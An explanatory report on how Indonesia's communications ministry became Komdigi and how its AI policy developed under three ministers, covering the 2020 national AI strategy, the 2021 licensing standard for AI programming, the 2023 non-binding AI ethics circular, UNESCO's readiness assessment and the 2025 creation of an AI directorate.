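# How Indonesia's Kominfo became Komdigi, and how AI entered its work under three ministers

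## The ministry before July 2023, and AI under Johnny G. Plate

Komdigi, Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs, oversees telecommunications, online content and digital policy, and now drafts the national rules on AI. For most of its history the ministry, known as Kominfo until October 2024, licensed networks and policed content, and the powers it gained in those years largely determine what it can do about AI.

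### From press control to digital policy

The ministry descends from the Department of Information, which Indonesia's first government set up on 19 August 1945, two days after the declaration of independence. Under Suharto's New Order, the department became the regime's propaganda arm and controlled the press through licences. A 1984 regulation by the information minister, for instance, required publishers to incorporate as limited companies before they could get a permit. President Abdurrahman Wahid abolished the department in 1999, arguing that it silenced free thought.

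In 2001 President Megawati Soekarnoputri created a State Ministry of Communication and Information. It became the Department of Communication and Informatics in 2005 and the Ministry of Communication and Informatics, or Kominfo, in 2009.

By then, Kominfo had a very wide range of responsibilities. Its *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Republik Indonesia Nomor 3 Tahun 2021* (2021), a regulation setting standards for businesses in its sectors, covers courier agents, internet cafés, premium-rate text messages and blockchain developers. Telecoms companies had to use certified equipment and pay into a fund for universal service. Internet cafés had to promise to filter out pornography, gambling and violence. The ministry also had its own agency, BAKTI, to bring networks to poor and remote regions.

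A separate rule, Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, requires private electronic system operators (the Indonesian legal term for anyone running an online service or information system), including foreign ones, to register with the ministry or face blocking. Critics objected that registration could give the government access to users' personal data. In July 2022 Kominfo blocked unregistered services including PayPal, Yahoo and the games shop Steam, then restored access to those three by 2 August. Blocking is the ministry's bluntest power over foreign technology companies, and the ministry can use it without an AI law.

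### What each kind of rule can do

Law 12 of 2011 ranks Indonesian rules, and a lower rule may not contradict a higher one. Five kinds matter for AI policy.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Parliament, jointly with the president | Binds everyone and can create crimes | Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 |
| Government regulation | The president | Binding; carries out a law | Regulation 5 of 2021 on business licensing |
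| Presidential regulation | The president | Binding, without a vote in parliament; cannot create crimes | Regulation 54 of 2015 on Kominfo itself |
| Ministerial regulation | A minister | Binding where a higher rule calls for it or it falls within the ministry's authority | Regulation 3 of 2021 on business standards |
| Circular letter | A minister | Guidance, with no penalties of its own | AI ethics circular of 2023 |

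Kominfo could issue its 2021 business standards because Article 6 of the higher-ranking government regulation on licensing required ministers to set such standards. Without such a requirement, a minister can still issue a circular quickly, but nobody can be fined for ignoring it.

### A national AI strategy from another agency

Johnny G. Plate, a politician from the NasDem party, took over the ministry on 23 October 2019, according to GSMA's *Kominfo*, a short profile by the mobile operators' association. The main AI policy of his term was a national strategy prepared by BPPT, the Agency for the Assessment and Application of Technology, rather than by Plate. According to Asia Society, BPPT first held talks with government agencies, universities, industry associations and telecoms companies. It launched the strategy on 10 August 2020.

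BPPT's *Strategi Nasional Kecerdasan Artifisial Indonesia 2020-2045* (2020) names five priority sectors: health, bureaucratic reform, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities. It also sets out four areas of work that apply to all five: ethics and policy, talent, infrastructure and data, and industrial research. Under the strategy, AI is supposed to lift Indonesia's GDP by 10.5 percent by 2030 and by 22.5 percent by 2045.

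Five working groups wrote the document, and Kominfo had a small part in them. Its director general for informatics applications, Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, was one of 19 reviewers and sat in the group on infrastructure and data. Another Kominfo official, Mariam Fatima Barata, was one of 19 members of the group on ethics and policy, which an official from the research ministry chaired. Kominfo comes ninth in a list of eleven institutions with overlapping responsibilities for AI.

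The ethics chapter starts from Pancasila, Indonesia's founding state philosophy, and then sets out six conditions for trustworthy AI:

- human oversight
- technical robustness and security
- data governance and privacy
- transparency
- social and environmental welfare
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness

There are three levels of human oversight: a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, take part in its design and monitor its operation, or watch over its wider effects and decide whether and when to use it. The working group also held that AI cannot be a legal subject with rights and duties because it is a human product, so responsibility stays with people and organisations.

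BPPT listed the lack of AI ethics rules, a supervisory body and a national standard among Indonesia's weaknesses. Its main remedy was an ethics commission under the 2019 science law (Law 11 of 2019). The commission would be an ad hoc panel from several disciplines that could judge whether research and applications were ethically acceptable, investigate breaches of a code of ethics and impose sanctions. The research ministry would set up the commission, and BPPT would help write the code.

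Kominfo's tasks were more practical. It was to see the personal data protection bill through to passage, since AI cannot be separated from data. With the certification bodies, it was to map AI occupations and draw up competency standards. It also had to finish handing over information security, which a 2017 presidential regulation had moved to the national cyber agency, BSSN. Kominfo therefore had no formal lead role in AI ethics, though it would later take one on.

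The paper was not binding, either. BPPT wanted a presidential regulation that would oblige everyone involved to meet the strategy's targets, and proposed that the research ministry draft it. InfoKomputer's *Strategi Pemerintah Kembangkan Teknologi Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reporting remarks by BPPT's head Hammam Riza in March 2020, gave July of that year as the planned date for the regulation. It was still not in place in July 2023, when MFAT's *Creative and ICT*, a market report from New Zealand's foreign ministry, put it at the end of 2023 at the earliest, with implementing rules to follow by the end of 2025.

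Throughout Plate's term, the strategy was a reference document that ministries could follow or ignore. BPPT, which had written it, meanwhile lost its independence. *Priorities and Challenges of Indonesia's Artificial Intelligence National Strategy (Stranas KA)*, by the Indonesian digital rights group SAFEnet, describes BPPT as a research organisation under BRIN, the national research agency. With the strategy unsigned and BPPT absorbed into BRIN, the lead on AI rules was more or less open to any ministry that wanted it.

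### What Kominfo did about AI

Plate made his fullest known statement on AI on 16 November 2020, three months after the strategy's launch. VOI's *Kominfo Begins To Prepare AI Development Program* reported that he promised to train people, build an "ecosystem" and draft rules. He said, citing a McKinsey study, that AI could automate 52 percent of jobs in Indonesia, and added, "Robots will take human jobs, but, also create other jobs for humans."

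Most of what Plate offered under these headings was already under way for other reasons. For training, he pointed to the Digital Talent Scholarship, the National Digital Literacy Movement and a digital leadership programme, all general digital skills schemes. For the ecosystem he offered wider internet access and a National Data Center, and for rules the data protection bill. AI depends on connections, data centres and trained staff, but this was a digital infrastructure programme with AI as one more justification. Plate's later priorities were similar. Presenting the ministry's 2022 plans to a parliamentary commission in August 2021, he named infrastructure and preparing society for digital transformation, according to InfoKomputer's *Berapa Banyak Jumlah Perangkat Seluler di Indonesia Tahun Ini*.

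Parliament passed the data protection bill as the Personal Data Protection Law of 2022. It was the highest-ranking legal instrument among Kominfo's AI-related work under Plate. In 2020, according to VOI, Plate had said the bill covered "more or less" what was needed against the unintended consequences of AI. That was optimistic, because the law applies to AI only where a system handles personal data, and AI can cause harm without using any.

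The one rule Kominfo wrote specifically for AI is the fourth entry in an annex to the business standards that Plate signed on 1 April 2021, between blockchain development and the internet of things. The entry covers code 62015 in Indonesia's classification of business activities, "AI-based programming", which means consulting, analysis and programming that use machine learning, language processing, expert systems and similar techniques. Kominfo defined AI there as a form of programming by which a computer processes data accurately, a definition that, read literally, includes ordinary software such as a payroll program.

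A company in this category must be an Indonesian legal entity and has to

- write and apply an internal policy on data and AI ethics;
- show its innovations to the public, with due regard for privacy;
- employ at least one expert who meets the national competency standard for AI and data science;
- report on its business to the ministry once a year.

The company meets the standard by declaring that it will do these things. Kominfo classed the activity as medium-low risk, so no official checks anything before the company starts work. Supervision afterwards relies mainly on the yearly reports and on complaints. Sellers of premium-rate text messages were classed as medium-high risk, so officials verify their documents and test the service before it can operate.

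The duty to have an ethics policy was binding and came more than two years before the ministry's better-known circular. But the standard does not specify what the policy must contain, and the line for requirements on the product itself has only a dash. The standard therefore regulates who may sell AI programming, but not the systems they sell. It does not cover a bank or hospital that only uses AI. It is unclear whether Kominfo ever refused or penalised a company under the standard.

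Still, the category has lasted. Plate's successor, Budi Arie Setiadi, cited the 2021 regulation among the government's existing measures on AI, according to VOI's *See The Great Potential Of AI In Indonesia, Kominfo Prepares Ethical Guidelines*. Komdigi's *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Republik Indonesia Nomor 15 Tahun 2025* (2025) set newer standards for the same sectors, and it lists AI programming under the same code and with the same scope, according to Chambers' legal guide, *Artificial Intelligence in Indonesia*. A trial version of OSS, the government's licensing portal, renumbers the category 62194 under the 2025 business classification. Yet when Komdigi later answered questions about its AI policy, it dated the ethical groundwork to the 2023 circular, which was issued after Plate's time as minister.

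Apart from the November 2020 statement, there is little record of what Plate thought the ministry should do about AI, or whether he wanted it to take over any of the work that BPPT had given to others.

### The tower case

Plate's term ended over a mobile phone mast project, run by BAKTI, that the ministry began in late 2020. It was meant to bring 4G coverage to more than 7,900 places without a signal in Papua, Sulawesi, Borneo, Sumatra and East Nusa Tenggara. That November, Plate had counted the same push for internet access as a step towards an AI ecosystem. By May 2022, only 1,179 of the 10,000 base stations planned by the ministry and private companies stood, according to BenarNews' *Former Indonesian information minister sentenced to 15 years for corruption*. Officials blamed the pandemic, production problems and the fighting in Papua. Prosecutors found inflated prices and payments for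 unbuilt stations, and put the loss to the state at 8 trillion rupiah, about US$512 million.

The attorney general's office named Plate a suspect and detained him on 17 May 2023, Media Indonesia reported. His trial began in June. On 8 November the Jakarta Corruption Court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, fined him 1 billion rupiah and ordered him to repay 15.5 billion rupiah (roughly US$990,000), according to Associated Press (2023). The judges concluded that he had taken at least 11.5 billion rupiah in kickbacks from BAKTI's head, Anang Achmad Latif, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ex-communications minister gets 15 years in prison for corruption* (2023). Anang got 18 years, which the Supreme Court later cut to 10, according to ANTARA's *Kejagung hormati putusan MA pangkas vonis eks Dirut BAKTI Kominfo*.

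Plate denied wrongdoing and told the court that others had made him a scapegoat, and his lawyer announced an appeal. His party, NasDem, considered the arrest political. It belonged to the governing coalition but had endorsed an opposition figure, Anies Baswedan, for the 2024 presidential election. BenarNews reported that the party had complained that the government was targeting its members.

The case did the most visible damage to the ministry's largest line of work. It removed the minister and the head of the agency that built rural networks, and left prosecutors going through the accounts of an unfinished flagship project. The ministry was doing little work on AI, and there is no sign that the case stopped any of it. But the case left Kominfo without a permanent minister half a year after the release of ChatGPT, when governments elsewhere were working out how to respond to generative AI.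 Mahfud MD, the coordinating minister for political, legal and security affairs, ran Kominfo alongside his own ministry until July 2023.

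## Budi Arie Setiadi, Nezar Patria and the AI ethics circular, 2023–2024

President Joko Widodo filled the vacancy on 17 July 2023 by appointing Budi Arie Setiadi as minister and Nezar Patria as deputy minister, a political post. Budi Arie had been deputy minister for villages and led Projo, a volunteer organisation that campaigned for Widodo in 2014 and 2019. With an election due in February 2024, many observers thought the president was placing loyalists in the government.

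Nezar had worked as a journalist at Tempo, chaired the Alliance of Independent Journalists and served as editor-in-chief of The Jakarta Post. Much of what he later said about AI concerned disinformation and faked images, subjects close to his work in journalism.

### Nezar takes up AI

On 30 August 2023, six weeks after the appointments, the ministry announced that it was writing ethical guidelines for AI, according to Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Nezar did much of the public explaining. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the ministry's magazine Kominfo Next, quotes him on the subject at events in London, Yogyakarta, Semarang and Jakarta, all in November 2023.

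Nezar made the London remarks at Britain's AI Safety Summit, where governments discussed the risks of the most advanced models. He asked everyone involved to take responsibility for AI throughout its life cycle, and called for a more inclusive global forum to discuss it. But his main recommendation was that global companies work with local ones and pass on their technology, so that poorer countries could build AI too.

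In Indonesia he talked more about harm. In Yogyakarta he warned that people were using deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, images or sound) to put women into pornography. In Semarang he listed bias, false output and discrimination among the dangers of AI. At a Jakarta meeting on children's safety online he also mentioned benefits of AI, such as helping parents limit screen time.

On 27 November the ministry held a discussion of the draft guidelines with outside groups. Nezar said it was also consulting academics, civil society and other ministries, including those for health and education. The main model was UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which 193 countries had adopted. He also cited Singapore's governance framework, China's new rules on generative AI and the European Union's draft law, which sorts AI systems by risk. He said Indonesia should start thinking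 about legally binding rules.

### What the circular says

On 19 December, Budi Arie signed Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. The draft had covered only companies in the AI programming category that Kominfo created in 2021. The law firm Hiswara Bunjamin & Tandjung notes in *Ethical Guidelines on Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Indonesia* that the final version also covers public and private electronic system operators that do AI-based programming. Budi Arie said the circular also applies to foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, according to Djawanews' *Resmi Kominfo Terbitkan Surat Edaran Etika Kecerdasan Buatan*.

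The circular defines AI as a form of programming on a computer device that processes or analyses data precisely. This definition is close to the 2021 one and just as loose. Hiswara Bunjamin & Tandjung considers it broader than the definitions used in the European Union, Australia and Singapore. The circular describes the "implementation" of AI as research, product development, marketing and use, including consulting, analysis and programming.

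The circular centers on nine ethical values. InfoKomputer's *Usai SE Etika AI Terbit Kominfo Siapkan Regulasi Khusus Atur AI* reprints them along with the duties that follow.

| Value | What the circular asks |
|---|---|
| Inclusivity | Respect equality, justice and peace when producing information and innovations for the common good |
| Humanity | Protect human rights, social relations, religious beliefs and people's opinions |
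| Security | Keep users and their data safe, and put users' rights first |
| Accessibility | Give every user the same right to use AI-based technology, without discrimination |
| Transparency | Be open about the data used, to prevent its misuse |
| Credibility and accountability | Make sure that AI-generated information is trustworthy and that someone can answer for it when it reaches the public |
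| Personal data protection | Follow the data protection rules |
| Sustainable development and environment | Weigh the effects on people, the environment and other living things |
| Intellectual property | Follow the intellectual property rules |

Two of the nine values, on personal data and intellectual property, mostly restate laws that companies must already follow. The intellectual property value doesn't settle whether other people's work can be used as training data, or who is the author and owner of what an AI system produces. Indonesia had no clear rules on either question, as the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners notes in *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence*. The transparency value is also weaker than it sounds, because companies "may", rather than must, tell entitled users how they handle data.

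According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, the circular has only one key requirement, that companies and operators doing AI programming write and apply internal ethics guidelines. Companies in the 2021 licensing category already had to have such a policy, and the circular gave them content for it.

Under the circular, companies and operators should also protect the public, especially when using people's data, prevent racism and other harm, manage risks and crises, and comply with applicable AI regulations. Developers should share information about their technology so that others can avoid damage from it, and should help educate the public. The circular makes the government, operators and users jointly responsible for supervision, which leaves it unclear who should do the checking.

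The circular's most specific limit, in the wording that InfoKomputer reprints, is that AI should not determine policies or make decisions "concerning humanity". That phrase could cover a court sentence or a hospital's choice of patients, and perhaps much more. Both law firms read the limit as a ban on AI as the *sole* decision-maker. This is a considerably weaker rule, since a company could keep an automated decision as long as a person also had a part in it.

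### A bank with a chatbot

Suppose an Indonesian bank adds a chatbot to its app to answer questions about accounts and loans. The bank is a private electronic system operator because it runs an online service. The circular plainly covers the bank if its own staff built the chatbot. It is less certain whether the circular applies if the bank bought the chatbot from a supplier, because it addresses operators that do AI programming but also counts "use" as part of implementing AI.

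Assuming the circular applies, the bank should have an internal AI ethics policy, keep account data safe, serve customers without discrimination and make sure the chatbot's answers are reliable. If the chatbot also turns down loan applications, the bank should probably involve an employee, at least if refusing a loan counts as a decision concerning humanity.

Under the circular, the bank does not have to register the chatbot with Kominfo, test it before launch, tell customers they are talking to a machine, set a maximum error rate or offer a way to reach a human. A customer who gets a wrong interest rate from the chatbot cannot claim compensation under the circular. If the chatbot reveals someone's balance to a stranger, the Personal Data Protection Law applies, as it would without the circular.

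In April 2025 another regulator, the Financial Services Authority (OJK), issued more detailed guidance for banks' use of AI. The framework covers human oversight, faulty models and cybersecurity, according to a legal overview by Morrison Foerster. OJK describes the framework as a minimum benchmark for the sector.

### Soft rules and existing law

The circular was not binding, and nobody at the ministry claimed it was. ANTARA (2023) reported that Budi Arie called it a guideline and a "bridge" to a fuller law, and said that AI developers and users remained subject to the information and electronic transactions law and the data protection law. ANTARA also mentioned sanctions for companies that violate the circular, but these would have to come from those two laws.

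Ary Fitria Nandini, a legislative drafter in the ministry's Legal Bureau, later set out the case for a circular in *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*. The circular was meant to fill the legal gap until binding rules were ready, and she called this kind of soft law a "regulatory shock absorber". Kominfo also had little groundwork for anything more ambitious. Nandini acknowledges that the ministry's strategic plan for 2020–2024 did not mention AI.

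Outside the ministry, Wahyudi Djafar, director of the digital rights group ELSAM, welcomed the approach as a suitable early step, and the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners thought ethical guidelines appropriate for a young industry. But the firm also reported that the ministry acknowledged having no real enforcement power under the circular. In May 2024 a Kominfo official, Hario Bismo Kuntarto, said he hoped further work would allow the ministry to enforce the circular better.

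Nezar answered that courts could give the circular some weight. At a forum on 19 January 2024, he said that a judge hearing an AI case under existing law might be more lenient towards a company that had followed the ethical values and harsher towards one that had not, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP* (2024). A judge could do this but is not obliged to, and the circular helps only when someone has already broken another law.

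A stronger tool is Article 40A, a new provision of the electronic transactions law. It lets the government order an electronic system operator to adjust its system or take other specific action to keep the digital environment fair, accountable, safe and innovative, and the operator must comply. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners reported that a senior official suggested the ministry could use this power against companies that ignored the AI ethics requirements. The circular might therefore have had some force, although a company could hardly tell in advance which lapse would lead to an order.

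Of the two laws Budi Arie had named as the circular's backstop, the 2022 data protection law was the less reliable because it remained unfinished throughout his first year as minister. In August 2024, his list of the ministry's urgent tasks included writing the law's implementing rules and setting up the institutions to carry it out. Enforcement was still weak in July 2025, according to a policy report covered in The Jakarta Post's *RI struggles with regulatory infrastructure gaps in AI adoption* (2025).

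The case for starting with non-binding rules also depended on binding ones following fairly soon. In December 2023 Budi Arie promised to begin preparing them "in the near future" and to discuss them with parliament. A month later Nezar spoke of a ministerial regulation on AI governance. On 2 October 2024 he was talking about a law again, and said it should not hold back innovation, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Pastikan Penyusunan Regulasi AI Utamakan Prinsip Inovasi* (2024). Hiswara Bunjamin & Tandjung noted that BRIN was meanwhile drafting its own presidential regulation. When Budi Arie left the ministry in October 2024, the circular was its only general guidance on AI.

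### UNESCO's assessment

In 2024 Kominfo also let outsiders examine how ready Indonesia was for AI. UNESCO launched its Readiness Assessment Methodology in Jakarta on 27 May. Its five parts cover law, society and culture, science, the economy, and technology and infrastructure, according to Rumah Pemilu's *Unesco Launches Instrument for Assessment of a Country's AI Readiness*. Assessors combine figures, such as a country's cybersecurity score, with questions that need judgement. For instance, they ask whether the country has a data protection law and how well it protects people.

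Such an assessment usually takes six months, but Indonesia wanted to finish by September, as Jet Damazo-Santos reported in *Indonesia launches fast-tracked Unesco assessment of AI readiness* (2024). UNESCO and Kominfo presented the results on 4 October. Indonesia was the first country in Southeast Asia to complete the assessment.

The experts found widespread worry about jobs. Hammam Riza, one of the experts and the head of BPPT when it wrote the national strategy, said people in rural areas feared losing work to AI, while those in cities talked more about adopting it responsibly. He also said that unequal access to information made bias more likely, and that the public needed to know more about AI. Another expert, Bambang Riyanto Trilaksono, pointed to low research funding, according to ANTARA's *Kominfo UNESCO selesaikan penilaian kesiapan Indonesia gunakan AI*. The assessment also estimated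 that Indonesia would need 9 million more technology workers by 2030, The Jakarta Post reported.

The job findings record people's fears and are weak evidence of how many jobs AI had replaced. The shortage of research money is stronger evidence of weakness, and it is consistent with the assessment's finding that Indonesian AI research lagged behind that of neighbouring countries.

The report recommended a National AI Agency to coordinate work across sectors, along with regulations that meet global ethical standards, according to VOI's *Indonesia Becomes The First Southeast Asian Country To Complete UNESCO AI Preparation*. This was awkward for Kominfo, which had helped carry out the assessment and had just established itself as the main source of AI guidance, because a new agency could take over part of that role. But the proposal had a good reason behind it, since Kominfo does not run the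 hospitals, schools and banks where much of the AI use that needs rules takes place. Hario had made a similar point at the launch, when he said that the ministry had started from the technology although AI cut across many sectors.

### The data-centre attack and a second deputy

In June 2024, while the assessment was under way, ransomware hit Kominfo's temporary national data centre. Ransomware locks data so that attackers can demand payment for its release. Other government bodies also kept their data at the centre, so the attack disrupted public services well beyond the ministry.

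The attack hurt Kominfo's credibility because, six months earlier, it had told companies in its circular to keep data secure and prepare for crises. Plate had also presented a national data centre as part of the foundation for AI in Indonesia. After the attack, other agencies had a reason to hesitate before trusting Kominfo with the data that AI in public services would need.

On 19 August Widodo appointed a second deputy minister, Angga Raka Prabowo. Budi Arie explained that the ministry had a heavy workload and little time, as Daniel A. Fajri reported in *Jokowi Taps Angga Raka Prabowo as Deputy Minister of Communication and Information* (2024). The work he listed included the data protection rules, online gambling, the management of national data and the use of AI in public services.

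Politics may have played a part too. Angga was deputy secretary general of Gerindra, the party of Prabowo Subianto, who had won the February election and was due to become president in two months.

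## How Kominfo became Komdigi, October 2024 to early 2025

Prabowo took office on 20 October 2024 and announced his cabinet that evening. Meutya Hafid took over the renamed ministry of communication and digital affairs, and Budi Arie moved to the ministry for cooperatives. Nezar and Angga stayed on as deputy ministers, according to the cabinet secretariat's *President Prabowo Subianto Announces "Red and White" Cabinet Lineup* (Setkab, 2024). The ministry therefore kept Nezar, its main speaker on AI, under the new minister.

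Meutya had been a broadcast journalist and then a member of parliament, as Damazo-Santos noted in *Indonesia's new cabinet emphasizes digital issues, signals economic continuity* (2024). She had also led the parliamentary commission that dealt with information. In *Will President Prabowo prove to be a digital messiah for Indonesia?*, an article for the public-sector technology site GovInsider, Azhar therefore expected her to know the ministry's problems already.

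### Three regulations in three months

On 21 October Prabowo issued Presidential Regulation 139 of 2024, which lists the 48 ministries of his government, including Komdigi under its new name. Under Article 3, Komdigi and the investment ministry, which also had a new name, had to carry on with their old duties until the president issued new regulations for them. For Komdigi, this lasted about two weeks. Article 33 adds that ministries should use the staff, assets and budget they already had.

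The regulation also puts Komdigi under the coordinating minister for political and security affairs, along with the defence ministry, the armed forces and the police. The ministries for industry and trade answer to the coordinating minister for the economy, and the science ministry answers to a third coordinating minister. This grouping suits Komdigi's work policing content but is less convenient for AI policy, which also needs researchers and companies.

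Prabowo replaced the old duties on 5 November with Presidential Regulation 174 of 2024, which deals only with Komdigi. It repealed Presidential Regulation 22 of 2023, signed by Widodo a month before Plate's arrest. Under the 2023 regulation, the ministry made policy on four subjects: radio spectrum and equipment, post and telecoms services, "informatics applications", and public information. The new list has six:

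- digital infrastructure
- government digital technology
- the digital ecosystem
- supervision of the digital space
- personal data protection
- public communication and media

Most of these describe existing work in new words, but personal data protection was not on the 2023 list, even though Kominfo had written the bill on it. Unlike the 2023 regulation, the 2024 one also lets the president give the ministry other functions. Neither regulation mentions AI.

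AI appears one level further down. In an Indonesian ministry, the president decides on the directorates general, the large departments directly under the minister. The minister decides on the directorates inside them, with written approval from the minister for administrative reform. Meutya set Komdigi's directorates on 10 January 2025 in *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Digital Republik Indonesia Nomor 1 Tahun 2025* (2025), which replaced Kominfo's 2021 structure. Ministries had until 31 December to finish their new structures, according to Setkab's *President Prabowo Issues Regulation on Duties and Functions of State Ministries* (2024), so she was ten days late. Officials kept their old posts until someone filled the new ones, so some of the new units probably existed only in the regulation at first.

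### Reasons for the new name

According to VOI, Meutya said that the president himself had ordered the change so that the name would include "digital". She also said, vaguely, that the ministry's focus had moved from growth to the sustainability of digitalisation. More concretely, she wanted one directorate general for digital government and another for the digital ecosystem, where Indonesian apps could develop and cooperation with global technology companies could improve.

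But Meutya said the ministry's focus at the time was supervision. She promised to fight online gambling and illegal financial transactions, and to make the internet safer for children and women. Kominfo had done similar work for years. The aims that VOI reported did not include AI.

Prabowo himself was mainly interested in how the government delivers services. In his inaugural speech he presented digital technology as a way to prevent corruption and get subsidies to families who need them. When he met Meutya on 13 January 2025, they discussed digital transformation and e-government, according to Setkab's *President Prabowo Subianto Shows Concern on Digitalization, E-Government in Meeting with Minister* (2025). She said afterwards that he wanted digitalisation to make public services transparent.

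*Naskah Akademik Rancangan Peraturan Menteri Komdigi tentang OTK* (2024), the ministry's background paper for the new structure, explains the change more fully. It argues that the change was more than a new name because Komdigi was now the "leading sector" for Indonesia's digital transformation. It also says that the ministry's scope had grown with the October regulation. This claim was premature because the regulation had kept the old duties in place.

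The paper is more convincing on what was wrong with Kominfo:

- Two directorates shared the work of licensing radio frequencies. One ran the information system and the other issued the permits, so even small changes took a lot of coordination.
- Several units did similar work on digital literacy and on hoaxes.
- Three units ran public websites with overlapping content.
- New tasks had no official in charge and no suitable unit.
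- Other ministries and local governments were unsure what Kominfo's role in digital transformation was.

Much of the paper still uses Kominfo's name and its old abbreviations, so officials may well have started on this diagnosis before Prabowo chose the new name. If so, the new president gave them a chance to make changes they already wanted.

### Four directorates general become five

Kominfo had four directorates general. One managed radio spectrum, satellite orbits and equipment standards. Another licensed postal, telecoms and broadcasting services and worked on network access. The directorate general for informatics applications had the widest range of work, from government software and the digital economy to the control of online services. The fourth handled public information and government public relations.

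Komdigi has five directorates general. The regulations don't specify which old unit became which new one, but comparing their written duties makes most of the matches fairly clear.

| New directorate general | Main work | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Infrastructure | Spectrum, satellite orbits, equipment certification, telecoms networks | Spectrum and equipment, merged with network policy from post and telecoms |
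| Government Digital Technology | Government infrastructure, apps and domain names; digital services in the regions | Split off from informatics applications |
| Digital Ecosystem | Start-ups, games, AI, post and broadcasting; licences for post, telecoms and broadcasting | Post and telecoms, merged with the digital economy part of informatics applications |
| Digital Space Supervision | Private online services, content, electronic signatures, data protection, investigations | Split off from informatics applications |
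| Public Communication and Media | Public information, government public relations, media | Public information, mostly renamed |

It is hard to tell whether the Digital Infrastructure directorate general came from a reform or only a renaming. CAICT's *Indonesia*, a notice from a Chinese state research institute, reports that the spectrum and equipment directorate general took its new name on 13 January 2025. The only changes it mentions for equipment makers are a new logo and a new number format on certificates. Meutya, however, described a merger of that directorate general with the one for post and telecoms.

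Both descriptions are incomplete, because the old post and telecoms directorate general was divided between two successors. Digital Infrastructure gained work on telecoms networks, including the technical guidance of BAKTI, the agency at the centre of Plate's corruption case. Post, broadcasting and the licensing of telecoms companies went to Digital Ecosystem.

The biggest change was splitting up the directorate general of informatics applications, whose head had been responsible for building government systems, promoting digital business and controlling online services. These jobs can conflict, because an official who wants to attract a platform may hesitate to punish it. Under Komdigi, promotion and control have separate heads, although both report to Meutya.

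Government Digital Technology also inherited a difficult project, the National Data Centre. The background paper describes a centre that would hold every ministry's data, replacing the scattered systems the ministries ran themselves. The ministry wrote the paper in the same year that ransomware hit its temporary national data centre. One central store may be easier to defend than dozens of small ones, but a successful attack on it would do more damage.

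### The AI directorate

The Directorate of Artificial Intelligence and New Technology Ecosystems is one of five directorates in Digital Ecosystem, besides its secretariat. One of the others handles post and broadcasting, including postage stamps and stamp collecting. The AI directorate drafts policy, carries it out, monitors the results and reports on them. Article 128 of the ministerial regulation lists its subjects:

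- the operation, development and acceleration of AI and other new technologies
- the business climate
- interoperability, meaning that different systems can work together
- standards
- cooperation
- the digitalisation of priority sectors
- trials in a restricted space or an isolated environment

The last item is what regulators usually call a sandbox. A company tests a product under limited conditions while officials watch, and both learn what could go wrong before the product reaches the public. The regulation allows the directorate to prepare such trials but does not specify who may take part, how long a trial lasts or whether any rules are suspended during it.

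These duties are mostly about promotion. "Standards" and policy on the "operation" of AI could include safety or ethics, but the article mentions neither. It also gives the directorate no power to inspect companies or impose penalties. The focus on promotion is odd, since Kominfo's best-known work on AI was an ethics circular.

Digital Space Supervision holds most of the powers over harmful uses of AI. Suppose a start-up makes an app that imitates people's voices. The AI directorate could arrange a trial of the app, and another directorate in Digital Ecosystem could help the company find investors. Once the app is public, a directorate in Digital Space Supervision registers it as a private electronic system. If users complain, another directorate in Digital Space Supervision can impose administrative sanctions. If criminals use the app for fraud, the Directorate of Digital Investigation,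 which has its own forensic laboratory, may take up the case under the electronic transactions law.

If a ministry wanted to use the app for its telephone service, Government Digital Technology would be responsible, because it handles new technology in government applications. Training belongs to Komdigi's human resources agency, which runs scholarships and certification for digital workers. The AI directorate can write policy that affects all of this work, but its director has no authority over the officials who do it.

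Kominfo does not appear to have had a comparable unit. The 2023 regulation does not mention AI, and the background paper's complaint that new tasks had no unit fits what is known of Kominfo's AI work. A smaller team in the structure Kominfo adopted in *Peraturan Menteri Komunikasi dan Informatika Republik Indonesia Nomor 12 Tahun 2021* (2021) may still have had AI among its tasks. Even so, a named directorate gives other ministries and companies an office to contact and gives AI a place in the ministry's planning and budget requests.

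The directorate is easy to change, however. Meutya appoints its director herself, while the president appoints the directors general. With the approval of the minister for administrative reform, she or a later minister could also rename, merge or close the directorate without a new presidential regulation.

### A real change or a new label?

Azhar called the renaming a strategic move that showed Prabowo was serious about digitalisation. He compared it with changes in Singapore, which renamed its communications ministry the Ministry of Digital Development and Information in 2024, and in Malaysia, which created a separate Ministry of Digital in 2023. Damazo-Santos likewise saw a stronger emphasis on digital matters in the new cabinet.

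Some of the changes at the ministry were only in name, which is weak evidence of commitment. For example, the minister's expert adviser on "technology" became an adviser on "technology and digital transformation". The inspectorate and the human resources agency continued much as before. The ministry's formal field changed little, from "communication and informatics" to "communication and information", without the word "digital".

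The ministry's duties and units point to a real reorganisation. It separated promotion from control, made one unit clearly responsible for data protection and created an AI directorate, none of which was necessary for a new name. Prabowo also renamed the investment ministry, so the new name alone is weaker evidence of his plans for digital policy.

Funding would be the best test, but there is little evidence about it. The October regulation required ministries to work within their existing budgets, and neither the November regulation nor the January one sets aside a sum for AI. Azhar feared that Prabowo's free school meals programme, which began on 6 January 2025 and was due to cost 71 trillion rupiah a year, would leave less money for other public services. The programme was also a possible customer for AI, since its head planned to use AI analysis to decide who should receive meals.

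Evidence of a strong commitment is weaker for AI than for digital policy in general. Azhar described the government's AI strategy as "quite light" and wrote that Prabowo did not want to push AI before people understood it. He cited an index of government AI readiness by the consultancy Oxford Insights, in which Indonesia scored 65.85, behind Malaysia at 71.40 and Singapore at 84.25. Such an index combines many indicators and is a poor measure of any one ministry, but Malaysia had also gone further by setting up a National AI Office to lead the country's AI work.

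A directorate two levels below one minister is also a poor substitute for the National AI Agency that UNESCO's assessment had recommended, especially since other ministries had doubted Kominfo's role even in digital policy. Meanwhile, Meutya was opening AI centres at universities. Azhar took this as a sign that the government wanted to build a community of researchers and companies before going further.

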